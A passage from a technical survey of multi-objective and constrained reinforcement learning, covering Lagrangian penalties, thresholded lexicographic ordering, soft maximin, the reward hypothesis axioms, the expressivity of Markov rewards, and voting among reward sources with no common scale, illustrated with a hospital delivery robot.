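For the robot, λ is the number of deliveries needed to offset one percentage point of spills. The fast policy exceeds the limit by two points and scores 10 − 2λ. The slow policy is one point inside the limit and scores 6 + λ. The fast policy scores higher if λ is below 4/3, and the slow one scores higher if λ is above it. At exactly 4/3 both score 7.33, and so does every mixture of them, including those that break the limit. Therefore, no fixed penalty makes the mixture that the hospital wants score higher than all the alternatives.

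The score of 7.33 is also the number of deliveries the best mixture makes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) draws on an earlier proof that these two numbers are always equal at the best λ, the value that minimizes the highest Lagrangian score. The right penalty can therefore be used to find the most deliveries the robot can make within the limit, but it may not be enough to identify the policy that makes them.

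Their general result is that every best policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best λ, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may not solve the constrained problem. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, it is the solution and a fixed penalty is enough. But sometimes every best policy for the constrained problem is random. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a best policy without randomness. In these cases it must therefore have several best policies, some of which don't solve the constrained problem.

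The tie can be even less informative than in the robot's case. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and otherwise as much as possible in a central one. From the centre it can go to either outer region, and from an outer region it can stay or return to the centre. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss is optimal, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region. With penalties, every policy gets the same score if both multipliers equal 1. Otherwise, the agent either returns to the centre as often as it can or stays in one outer region forever.

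Sometimes the designer wants a single policy with no coin toss. Suppose the robot also has a medium policy that makes 7 deliveries an hour and spills in 1 per cent of hours. This is the best single policy within the limit, but no penalty selects it. Like the policy that shared its time between two wards, it lies inside the convex hull. If it made 8 deliveries an hour, it would lie on the hull and any λ between 1 and 2 would select it. *DARC* (2026) proves a similar result for choosing among a language model's candidate responses. If the constrained choice lies on the hull, some fixed penalty selects the same response.

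### Raising and lowering the penalty

An algorithm can instead adjust the penalty as it goes. It divides time into periods and, in each one, follows a policy that maximises the Lagrangian for the current multiplier. At the end of the period it sets

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (average reward in the period − c))

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls while the robot has room to spare. With η at 0.5, and assuming that each period is long enough to show the true spill rate, the robot behaves as follows.

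| Period | λ | Policy | Deliveries an hour | Hours with a spill | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 10 | 3% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Fast | 10 | 3% | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Slow | 6 | 0% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Slow | 6 | 0% | 1 |

Periods 2 to 4 then repeat. The robot drives fast in one period out of three, so it averages 7.33 deliveries an hour and has a spill in 1 per cent of hours. But λ never settles at 4/3, and a designer who stops the algorithm and keeps its latest policy gets either the fast policy or the slow one.

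Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every limit if the updates continue indefinitely. The main reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest amount by which the reward in one step can differ from its limit. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the limits with some margin and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average rewards. If spills occur in 1 per cent of hours, the robot would need hundreds of hours per period to measure the rate well, and shorter periods would make λ noisy.

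They solve this by adding λ to the state. During training, the agent learns a policy for every value of λ, and after training it keeps updating λ and switches its behaviour as λ changes. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In a test that required the agent to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four respective regions, all 100 runs met every requirement.

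More common methods change the policy and the multiplier together in small steps. They can also meet the limits on average, but they respond slowly. In the task with two outer regions, the policy changed about 8,000 runs after the multiplier passed the point at which it should have, because the agent had to relearn what to do. An alternative is to save every policy from training and choose among them at random, but storing them all is impractical when each is a large neural network.

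A single multiplier also applies the same weight in every state. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) learns a separate multiplier for each state to train robots while people step in with imperfect corrections. The robot maximises its return but must keep its average deviation from the people's actions within a set multiple of the spread in those actions. It therefore has to stay close to what people did where they acted consistently, but has more freedom to find something better where their actions varied.

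### Limits on a single run and rewards after deployment

A limit can also apply to what happens within one run, such as at most one spill per shift. If the state records the spills so far, the robot can drive fast until the first spill and slowly for the rest of the shift. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises every run that breaks a limit. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy for the new problem also satisfies the original limit on average cost. But a policy can satisfy a limit and still be more cautious than the limit requires. In the earlier example, a large penalty keeps spills within the limit by selecting the slow policy, which loses 1.33 deliveries an hour.

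If the designer turns a threshold into a single reward, the agent receives that reward only at the end of the run, as with other non-linear utility functions. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain that a return can reach the threshold and later fall below it.

Keeping past rewards in the state also means that the agent still needs rewards after training, which *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes as a previously overlooked consequence. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it is learning. The sensors that measured rewards in training may be missing or too expensive where the agent works. A robot that keeps adjusting λ has the same problem, because it has to know when it has spilled a sample. A camera may detect spills in the training room, but the ward may not have one.

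Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but a prediction can lose information the agent needs. In their example, the utility is the smaller of two returns. An agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then chooses between the same two rewards. If it observes the first reward, it can choose the other one and score 4. If it has only the predicted average, (2, 2), it can't tell which to choose, so it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. A different first action guarantees a total of (3, 3), which scores 3. The agent should take that action if it will have only predicted rewards after deployment, so the designer should train it with the predictions from the start.

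### Priorities between sub-goals

A constrained MDP has no solution if the agent can't meet all the limits at once. *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that should avoid crashes, obey traffic rules and keep its passenger comfortable, in that order of priority. If another driver ignores the car's right of way, the car should wait, because avoiding a crash comes first.

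In a lexicographic ordering, a sub-goal affects the choice only between options that are equally good on every more important sub-goal. If a robot can use three routes, and avoiding spills is more important than speed, it compares speed only among the routes that are equally good at avoiding spills.

| Route | Hours without a spill | Deliveries an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ward corridor | 99.6% | 5 |
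| Main corridor | 99.2% | 8 |
| Loading bay | 97.0% | 10 |

A strict ordering selects the ward corridor and gives up three deliveries an hour for 0.4 percentage points of safety. Returns are seldom exactly equal, so the second sub-goal would rarely affect the choice. A thresholded ordering treats all values above a set level as equal. With a threshold of 99 per cent, the first two routes tie on safety and the robot takes the main corridor. If only the loading bay were open, the thresholded ordering would still select it, whereas a constrained MDP with the same limit would have no feasible policy.

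When the agent can meet every threshold at once, the order of priority makes no difference and the problem is a constrained MDP. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that otherwise a designer can add the thresholds one at a time, in order of importance, until the agent can't meet them all. This may require solving as many constrained MDPs as there are sub-goals. The order can also depend on a trigger. Tercan describes a model by Wray and colleagues in which priorities differ across the state space, so recharging could come first below 20 per cent charge and deliveries first above it.

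Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari introduced thresholds to this field in 1998 in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They discussed a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it never moves and starves. A sensible compromise is to eat enough to survive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. Their method caps the return for eating at the survival level, compares policies on this capped return first, and uses thefts to break ties.

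Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning applies the same comparison to individual actions. The agent caps each available action's Q-value for the most important sub-goal at the threshold, then keeps the actions with the highest capped value. It repeats this for the next sub-goal with the remaining actions, and makes the final choice using the last sub-goal, which has no threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same rule in terms of policies, where each sub-goal narrows the set left by the previous one.

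Gabor and colleagues tested a plain lexicographic ordering on noughts and crosses, with not losing as the first aim and finishing quickly as the second. When they checked every position the trained player could reach, it avoided defeat in 85 to 100 per cent of the endings, compared with 73 to 76 per cent for a player with only the first aim. But the second aim helped mainly by making the player try more moves, and the player with one aim did about as well when it used standard exploration methods.

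### Why thresholds on single actions can fail

A Q-value for the first sub-goal assumes that the agent will pursue that sub-goal from the next step onwards, but the agent may do something else. Suppose the robot's first priority is to reach the laboratory, which earns 1 point, and its second is to avoid jolts, which every move over the rough floor causes. The threshold for the first priority is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. When the robot is six steps from the laboratory, driving on has a Q-value of 0.59 and waiting for a step has a Q-value of 0.53. Both exceed the threshold and waiting causes no jolts, so the robot waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and never arrives.

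Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. At a threshold of 1, only the last step into the laboratory qualifies, so everywhere else the robot takes the quickest route and ignores jolts. Without discounting, waiting has the full value of 1 everywhere, because the robot could still reach the laboratory later. Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate the problem in a maze where an agent should reach a goal and, as a second priority, avoid bad tiles. The method works better when the second priority is speed, because the agent then has a reason not to wait.

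Rewards received during a run cause a different error. If the limit is five jolts in a run and the robot has already had four, it should accept only one more. A rule based only on future rewards would still allow five more. The Space Traders agent made a similar mistake when it applied its 88 per cent target only to the flight home.

Capping values before averaging them is a third source of error. Gabor and colleagues do this to calculate the capped return step by step, and they acknowledge that it can miss the best solution. Suppose the donkey needs 10 units of food and a path leads to 20 units or none with equal probability. The average is 10, which is enough, but the method first reduces the 20 to 10, gets an average of 5 and rejects the path.

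Some versions replace the threshold with a slack, the amount of value the agent may give up relative to the best available action. A designer might then ask for a journey at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest, instead of one that takes at most 30 minutes. Losses can build up if the agent uses the slack at every step. For example, giving up 10 per cent of the value at each of ten steps can leave only 35 per cent of it. Wray and colleagues proved that their method reaches the desired policy when the slack is small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu describe such slacks as generally too tight to express what users want.

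Tercan and Prabhu adjust the whole policy rather than judging single actions. Their algorithm estimates how a small change to the policy would affect each return, then moves the policy in the direction that improves the most important sub-goal still below its threshold. If that direction would reduce a more important return, the algorithm rotates it until it no longer does. It also keeps a safety margin, because a step estimated to leave a return unchanged can still reduce it if the return curves downwards.

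The algorithm solved problems that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, though not in every training run. In a maze where the first priority was to avoid bad tiles, seven of ten runs produced policies that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In a maze where the first priority was to reach the goal, four of ten runs did. In a third task, the agent had to find a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients at the end of a branching path. The algorithm found it with a suitable safety margin, while thresholded Q-learning and a version of the algorithm without the margin failed.

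### A hard threshold or a smooth trade-off

A smooth function can protect an important sub-goal without a sharp cut-off. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, compared the two approaches on several small tasks, including BreakableBottles. An agent carries bottles along a row of five tiles and must deliver two. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one on each tile in between, and a dropped bottle breaks.

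The agent receives two rewards. The performance reward is 25 points per delivered bottle minus 1 per step, and the safety reward penalises bottles on the ground. The researchers evaluated the result with a score hidden from the agent, which is the performance reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the ground. Carrying one bottle at a time takes 14 steps and scores 36.

The threshold agent first tried to bring its safety value up to a set level and only then considered performance. The smooth agent transformed each value x with the function

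f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

and chose the action with the highest total. Under this function, a gain of about 4.6 on one sub-goal makes up for a loss of 1 on the other, but a loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594. The function is smooth, yet it soon becomes almost as strict as a threshold. How soon depends on the units in which the designer measures each reward.

The scores below are averages over 100 repetitions. "During" covers the 5,000 training episodes, and "after" covers the 100 episodes that follow, in which the agent does not learn. In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of the way without trapping the box in a corner. In Doors, it should close doors behind it. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up a bottle it has dropped.

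| Task | Threshold, during | Smooth, during | Threshold, after | Smooth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | 6.54 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 3.87 | 4.38 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 27.99 | 43.63 | 43.64 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −10.29 | 40.00 | 4.36 |

In BreakableBottles, the smooth agent made better use of its training, but both agents ended with the same score. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to stalling by the threshold agent. While exploring, it sometimes reached a state in which every action that could finish the task carried an unacceptable safety risk, so it stopped making progress. The smooth agent always gave some weight to finishing. In some repetitions, the threshold agent's performance stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and caught up only at around episode 4,000.

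A further test supports this explanation. Rounding the smooth agent's safety values to the nearest whole number lowered its training score in BreakableBottles from about 6.6 to 4.1, and rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.4. The agent learned faster when it could detect small changes in safety.

Smith and colleagues accept that stalling, as the threshold agent does, is probably the right behaviour when safety is required and performance is optional. The smooth agent's advantage matters most when training happens in the real world and mistakes have serious consequences, since it also scored slightly better on safety while learning BreakableBottles.

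Sokoban is the strongest evidence for the threshold, because the smooth agent still performed badly there after training. Multiplying the safety reward by 10 raised the smooth agent's final score from 4.36 to 40, the same as the threshold agent's, so the smooth function could represent the right preference, but not at the original scale. The threshold also depended on scale, since both agents ended on −4 when the researchers divided the safety reward by 10. The researchers had expected the smooth agent to cope better with such changes, but the results were mixed.

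The Sokoban result also differs from an earlier one. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, reported training scores of 11.06 for the smooth agent and 10.91 for the threshold agent at the original scale. The comparison on that task is therefore less certain than the large gap in the later paper suggests.

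## Which combinations a single reward function can express

In two earlier examples, no choice of weights gave the right result. Giving 1 point for achieving both goals in the same run solved the problem for the robot that must deliver a sample and shut the door. But no fixed reward ranks all the policies correctly for the robot that may spill in at most 1 per cent of hours. Several theorems explain the difference.

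### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It proposes that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a designer's preferences must be like for this to be true. The designer compares lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible histories with a probability for each, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must satisfy five axioms, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility:

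- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
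- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

Mixtures define the "strength" in the fifth axiom. If γ(t) is 1, the designer must value a coin toss between "t then A" and B the same as a coin toss between "t then B" and A, so it doesn't matter which of the two futures the step t delays.

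The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward expresses them. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on earlier ones. The value u of a history then obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is step t followed by history h, and the designer ranks lotteries by their expected value. Because the discount can vary from step to step, the theorem covers discounted sums, undiscounted totals and long-run averages.

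The first four axioms are enough to give every history h a value u(h). The designer can then reward each step t with the change in value it causes, u(h·t) − u(h), although this reward may depend on the whole history. Adding memory to the state can therefore make a goal expressible if it breaks only the fifth axiom. Memory can't help if the goal breaks any of the first four, because every expected sum of rewards satisfies them.

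Consecutive sub-goals violate only the fifth condition. Until the hospital robot has visited the ward, the designer doesn't care whether it enters the laboratory or waits outside, but afterwards the designer wants it to enter. The visit turns indifference into a preference, which multiplying by γ(t) cannot do.

### Multiple objectives, constraints and risk

A designer can have several objectives without violating any of the five axioms. For example, a designer who trades speed against smooth driving at a fixed rate has preferences that satisfy all five. Other ways of combining returns can violate an axiom.

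If the designer ranks one policy above another only when it is at least as good for every source and better for at least one, the fast policy with returns (−20, −9) and the gentle one with (−35, −2) remain unranked. This violates completeness, because leaving the two policies unranked is different from being indifferent between them.

Maximising the smaller of two average returns violates the independence axiom. Serving only the north ward scores 0, and so does serving only the south ward. Mixing each plan equally with serving only the north ward leaves the first plan's score at 0 but raises the second's to 5, because each ward then gets five samples on average.

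A strict priority violates continuity. Suppose that any reduction in spills outweighs any gain in speed. Policy A makes six deliveries an hour and policy B makes five, both without spills, while policy C makes ten but sometimes spills. A is then better than B, and B is better than C. No mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, because A alone is better and any mixture that includes C involves some spills, which makes it worse.

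Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity, and the delivery robot's 1 per cent limit on hours with spills violates both. Under this limit, driving slowly (6 deliveries an hour, no spills) is better than driving fast (10 deliveries an hour, spills in 3 per cent of hours). By independence, replacing some slow hours with fast ones should make things worse. But driving fast a quarter of the time makes 7 deliveries an hour with spills in 0.75 per cent of hours, which is better than always driving slowly. Continuity fails because the best mixture, with 7.33 deliveries an hour, is already at the limit. Any more fast driving exceeds the limit, so no combination of that mixture and the fast policy is exactly as good as the slow policy.

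Attitudes to risk are a more mixed case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action with reward 0 and one with reward 1. It maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance in that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time, which is better if the penalty exceeds 2 points per unit of variance. The agent can do this only if it remembers the first reward.

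Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding memory to the state. A reward can then select the right policy, but it still can't rank every lottery as the variance penalty does. Under a large penalty, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1, but an even chance of 1 or 2 is worse than a certain 1, which breaks the independence axiom. A designer can avoid this by expressing caution as a utility of each run's total, such as its square root, which breaks only the fifth axiom.

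### The smallest task without a Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines tasks by the behaviour the designer wants. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (runs of a fixed length). For each kind, it proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

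Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and an acceptable policy takes each action in exactly one state. Suppose the hospital robot visits ward 1 and then ward 2, and puts up a red or blue label in each. The hospital requires only that the labels differ. Let r₁ and b₁ be the rewards for a red and a blue label in ward 1, and r₂ and b₂ the rewards in ward 2.

| Ward 1 | Ward 2 | Acceptable? | Return |
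|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | r₁ + γb₂ |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b₁ + γr₂ |
| Red | Red | No | r₁ + γr₂ |
| Blue | Blue | No | b₁ + γb₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to r₁ + b₁ + γ(r₂ + b₂), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because the first sum would then be larger. The same argument covers all three kinds of task, because ranking acceptable policies above unacceptable ones is itself an ordering and each policy here produces a single trajectory.

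This task breaks the fifth axiom, under which adding a first step can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. In ward 2, the designer prefers a blue label after a red one and a red label after a blue one, so the first label reverses the preference. If the state records the first label's colour, a reward of 1 for a second label of a different colour solves the problem.

The result also depends on whether the acceptable policies must have equal returns. Suppose the hospital objects only to two blue labels. If the other three policies must tie, the equation between the sums implies that the fourth has the same return. If they only need higher returns than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each red label and 0 for each blue one is enough.

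In another of their examples, which is less troubling, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish this policy from one that differs only in that state, since the two produce the same experience. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by comparing policies only by the histories they produce.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included sets that no Markov reward function could express. The proportion of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

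### An algorithm that finds a reward or rules one out

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for each kind of task. For a set of acceptable policies, it has four steps:

1. List the fringe, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable or fringe policy, calculate how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the unknown rewards.
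3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions, to find rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε can be positive, return those rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward exists.

Only the fringe needs checking, that is, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With ten states and four actions there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies, but each has only 30 neighbours that differ in one state. Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without ever reducing the return. Starting from an unacceptable policy, these changes must pass through a fringe policy before they reach the acceptable set. The unacceptable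 policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable one.

In the label example, the fringe consists of red–red and blue–blue. Each must have a return at least ε below that of either acceptable policy, so their returns must sum to at least 2ε less than those of the two acceptable policies. But the two sums are always equal, so ε can't be positive and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

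The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can be any number. If they must come from a finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard. The designer also needs to know the environment. The algorithm can look for one reward function that works in several buildings, but Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward function for each building and none that works in all of them.

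### When several objectives reduce to one

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers any rule that ranks policies by their average returns under a list of rewards. It shows that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of all policies, with the states, actions, dynamics and discount unchanged, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

A policy's return from any Markov reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If a single reward's ranking of policies depends only on their returns from the separate reward sources, two policies with the same returns from every source must tie. They must then have the same return from the single reward, so that return depends only on the source returns. Because all these returns are linear in the same frequencies, the single reward's return must be a weighted sum of the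 source returns.

Four common rules therefore have no equivalent reward, apart from cases where the rule has little to do.

| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority order | All the rewards rank policies in the same way, in opposite ways or not at all |
| Highest minimum average return | One source's return is never higher than any other's |
| Number of thresholds met | No threshold separates one policy from another |
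| One return, subject to a limit on another | Both rewards rank policies in the same way, or the limit never separates policies |

The theorem requires the reward to rank every policy correctly, not just to select the best one. Selecting the best one is much easier. Skalse and Abate prove that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal, but the designer would have to know the policy already to find that reward this way. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare imperfect ones correctly.

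If the delivery robot's medium policy makes 8 deliveries an hour with spills in 1 per cent of hours, a penalty of 1.5 deliveries per percentage point selects that policy over the fast and slow ones. But using the fast policy a quarter of the time and the medium one otherwise makes 8.5 deliveries an hour with spills in 1.5 per cent of hours. This mixture scores 6.25, higher than the slow policy's 6, even though the slow policy stays within the limit and an agent that stops improving at the mixture does not.

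A second theorem is that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A designer therefore can't make an agent risk-averse by replacing its reward with another Markov reward whose return is, say, the logarithm of the old return, because the agent would also need a record of the reward it has already received.

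Some conditions concern what an agent could do, such as a rule that a robot must always be able to get back to its charger. In a known building, the designer can list the positions from which the robot cannot reach its charger and penalise them. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward function expresses such a rule in every environment, unless the rule does not really depend on what the agent could do.

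### Where multi-objective reward ranks

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every ordering of policies that the other can.

Markov rewards are among the less expressive methods. Reward machines can express everything Markov rewards can and more. Multi-objective methods that apply a utility function to the returns of each run and then average the results are more expressive than reward machines, and methods that apply the function to the average returns are more expressive still. The latter can, for example, give full credit to any policy that succeeds at least half the time and no extra credit for succeeding more often, which no average over runs can express. The most general multi-objective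 version allows any ranking of return vectors, including strict priorities that no single number can represent.

This high position depends on allowing many rewards and any utility function. The version that uses average returns needs a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state to express every objective of its kind. With 100 states and four actions, that makes 40,000 rewards. If the utility function can be anything, one reward is as expressive as many, because the designer can choose a reward that gives every run a different return, so the return alone identifies the run. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods are too hard to optimise in general. They also consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, so their ranking doesn't fully describe agents with memory.

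None of the easier-to-use methods can express everything the others can. Linear temporal logic can express some orderings of policies that reward machines can't. But a formula is either true or false of a run, so in an environment without randomness it can't rank three deterministic policies in strict order, which a Markov reward can do.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a scalar reward, which is a single number. In their view, such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to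 learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums miss some of the best trade-offs and that no scalar can represent a strict priority. They reverse the claim about special cases by treating a single reward as a list of length one, which makes methods for lists the general ones. As biological evidence, they point out that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and that the brain values food more as hunger rises. They also compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment about a machine that consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips, and argue that an agent with several explicit objectives could take safety into account and explain which trade-off led to a bad decision.

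Skalse and Abate later proved the mathematical objection correct for strict priorities and for non-linear functions of average returns. The objection is weaker for a non-linear utility of each run, which a scalar reward can express if the state includes past rewards. The point about lists of length one is also inconclusive, because an agent with a list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing between policies, and if its preferences satisfy the five axioms, some scalar reward expresses them.

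The two sides also address different questions. Silver and colleagues are mainly concerned with which abilities could emerge from maximising a reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could produce some of these abilities, including knowledge and imitation, and that an agent might develop internal rewards, as animals did through evolution. But they consider it more practical to design several rewards from the start. Their strongest practical argument is that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change, even if a weighted sum can express its goals.

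Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede that a scalar reward can represent several drives. A fixed function can combine them, and if hunger changes the value of food, the state can include hunger. They see the main obstacle as the fact that many drives are requirements to meet rather than quantities to maximise. An animal that must gather food while keeping the risk to its survival below a limit faces a constrained MDP, and its best policy may have to be stochastic.

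This argument works for a budget on expected risk, which violates the independence axiom, but not for every biological limit. Overheating, for example, happens within a single life, so a reward function can include a fixed penalty for it if the state records temperature. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because grass is in no sense better or worse than grasshoppers. But their example compares products of evolution, and a designer can usually compare two policies for one robot.

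*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that many standard single-reward tests contain hidden weighted sums. In Hopper, where a simulated robot hops forward, the reward combines forward speed with a weight of 1.5, control cost with a weight of 0.001, and a bonus for not falling. Someone had to find those weights by trial and error, and the paper argues that a fixed scalar reward is not enough for agents that must cope with new environments. This argument concerns learning and design rather than expressibility, since a single reward function can by definition express a weighted sum.

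Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues in which a record of past rewards lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping its return within a given range. Vamplew and Foale note that an agent doesn't need this record if it has always earned the same total by the time it reaches a given state, for example because all rewards come at the end of the run.

### The four forms compared

In the table below, a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies correctly. A goal in the last column may still have a fixed reward that selects its best policy in a particular environment.

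| Form | Expressible as it stands | Expressible after adding memory | Not expressible by any fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | The final state shows whether the agent achieved every sub-goal | Success depends on earlier events that the state doesn't show | – |
| Consecutive | The state already shows progress | The state doesn't show progress | – |
| Simultaneous | Fixed weights | A non-linear utility of each run's returns | A non-linear trade-off between average returns |
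| Conditional: trigger | The state shows whether the condition holds | The condition depends on earlier events | – |
| Conditional: constraint | – | A fixed penalty for each run that exceeds a limit, as a substitute for a limit on the average | A limit on an average return |
| Conditional: strict priority | – | – | One average return takes absolute priority over another |

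## Reward sources with no common scale

A designer who writes the rewards for both speed and smooth driving can decide how many seconds of delay a jolt is worth. When different people issue the rewards, nobody has decided how much one person's reward is worth relative to another's. Shelton posed this problem in 2000 with the home entertainment system described earlier, giving every resident a dial for rewarding the system.

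Suppose Ana gives a film 6 points and the news 2, while Ben gives the film 1 point and the news 4. The film wins by 7 points to 6. If Ben doubles his numbers, the news wins by 10 to 8, although neither resident's tastes have changed. Ben could also square his numbers, or apply any other rule that keeps them in the same order. Residents who know they are training the system have a reason to alter their numbers in these ways.

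People's behavior doesn't reveal the right scale for their rewards. Doubling a reward function leaves its best policy the same, so a person's actions don't show which version they are following (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024, *Policy Aggregation*). Rewards designed by different programmers can also lack a common scale. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* describes how agents that add up their modules' rewards perform worse when the scales are incomparable, which makes separately written modules hard to reuse.

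### Votes instead of sums

Shelton's solution is to limit how much control each source has over the policy. The agent has no memory, so its policy depends only on its current observation x. The policy is a weighted average of votes:

π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x)vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

Both sums run over the sources s that are present. The vote vₛ(x, a) is the probability that source s assigns to action a, and αₛ(x) is the effort it puts into observation x. Each source's efforts add up to 1 across all observations. If Ana puts 0.8 of her effort into evenings and Ben puts in 0.4, Ana's vote gets two thirds of the weight in the evening. That leaves 0.2 and 0.6 for the morning, when Ben's vote gets three quarters of the weight. Neither of them gets more effort by giving larger rewards.

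The votes themselves can't be reused once a source leaves, because each was chosen in response to the others. Shelton's example has one observation and two actions. Suppose Ana wants only films, and Ben wants films half the time and news half the time. Ana votes (1, 0). Ben's best reply is (0, 1), because the average is then (0.5, 0.5), which is what he wants. If Ana leaves and the system keeps Ben's vote, it shows only news.

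The algorithm therefore stores each source's preferences and calculates the votes from them. It models a source's return, here the average reward per step, as

R̂ₛ = bₛ − aₛ Σ βₛ(x)Dₛ(x)

where the sum is over observations. The weight βₛ(x) is how much the source cares about observation x, and Dₛ(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source's preferred policy pₛ and the actual policy π:

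Dₛ(x) = Σ pₛ(x, a) ln[pₛ(x, a)/π(x, a)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and increases as they differ more. If Ben wants an even split, the divergence is 0.02 for a policy of 60 per cent films and 0.51 for a policy of 90 per cent films.

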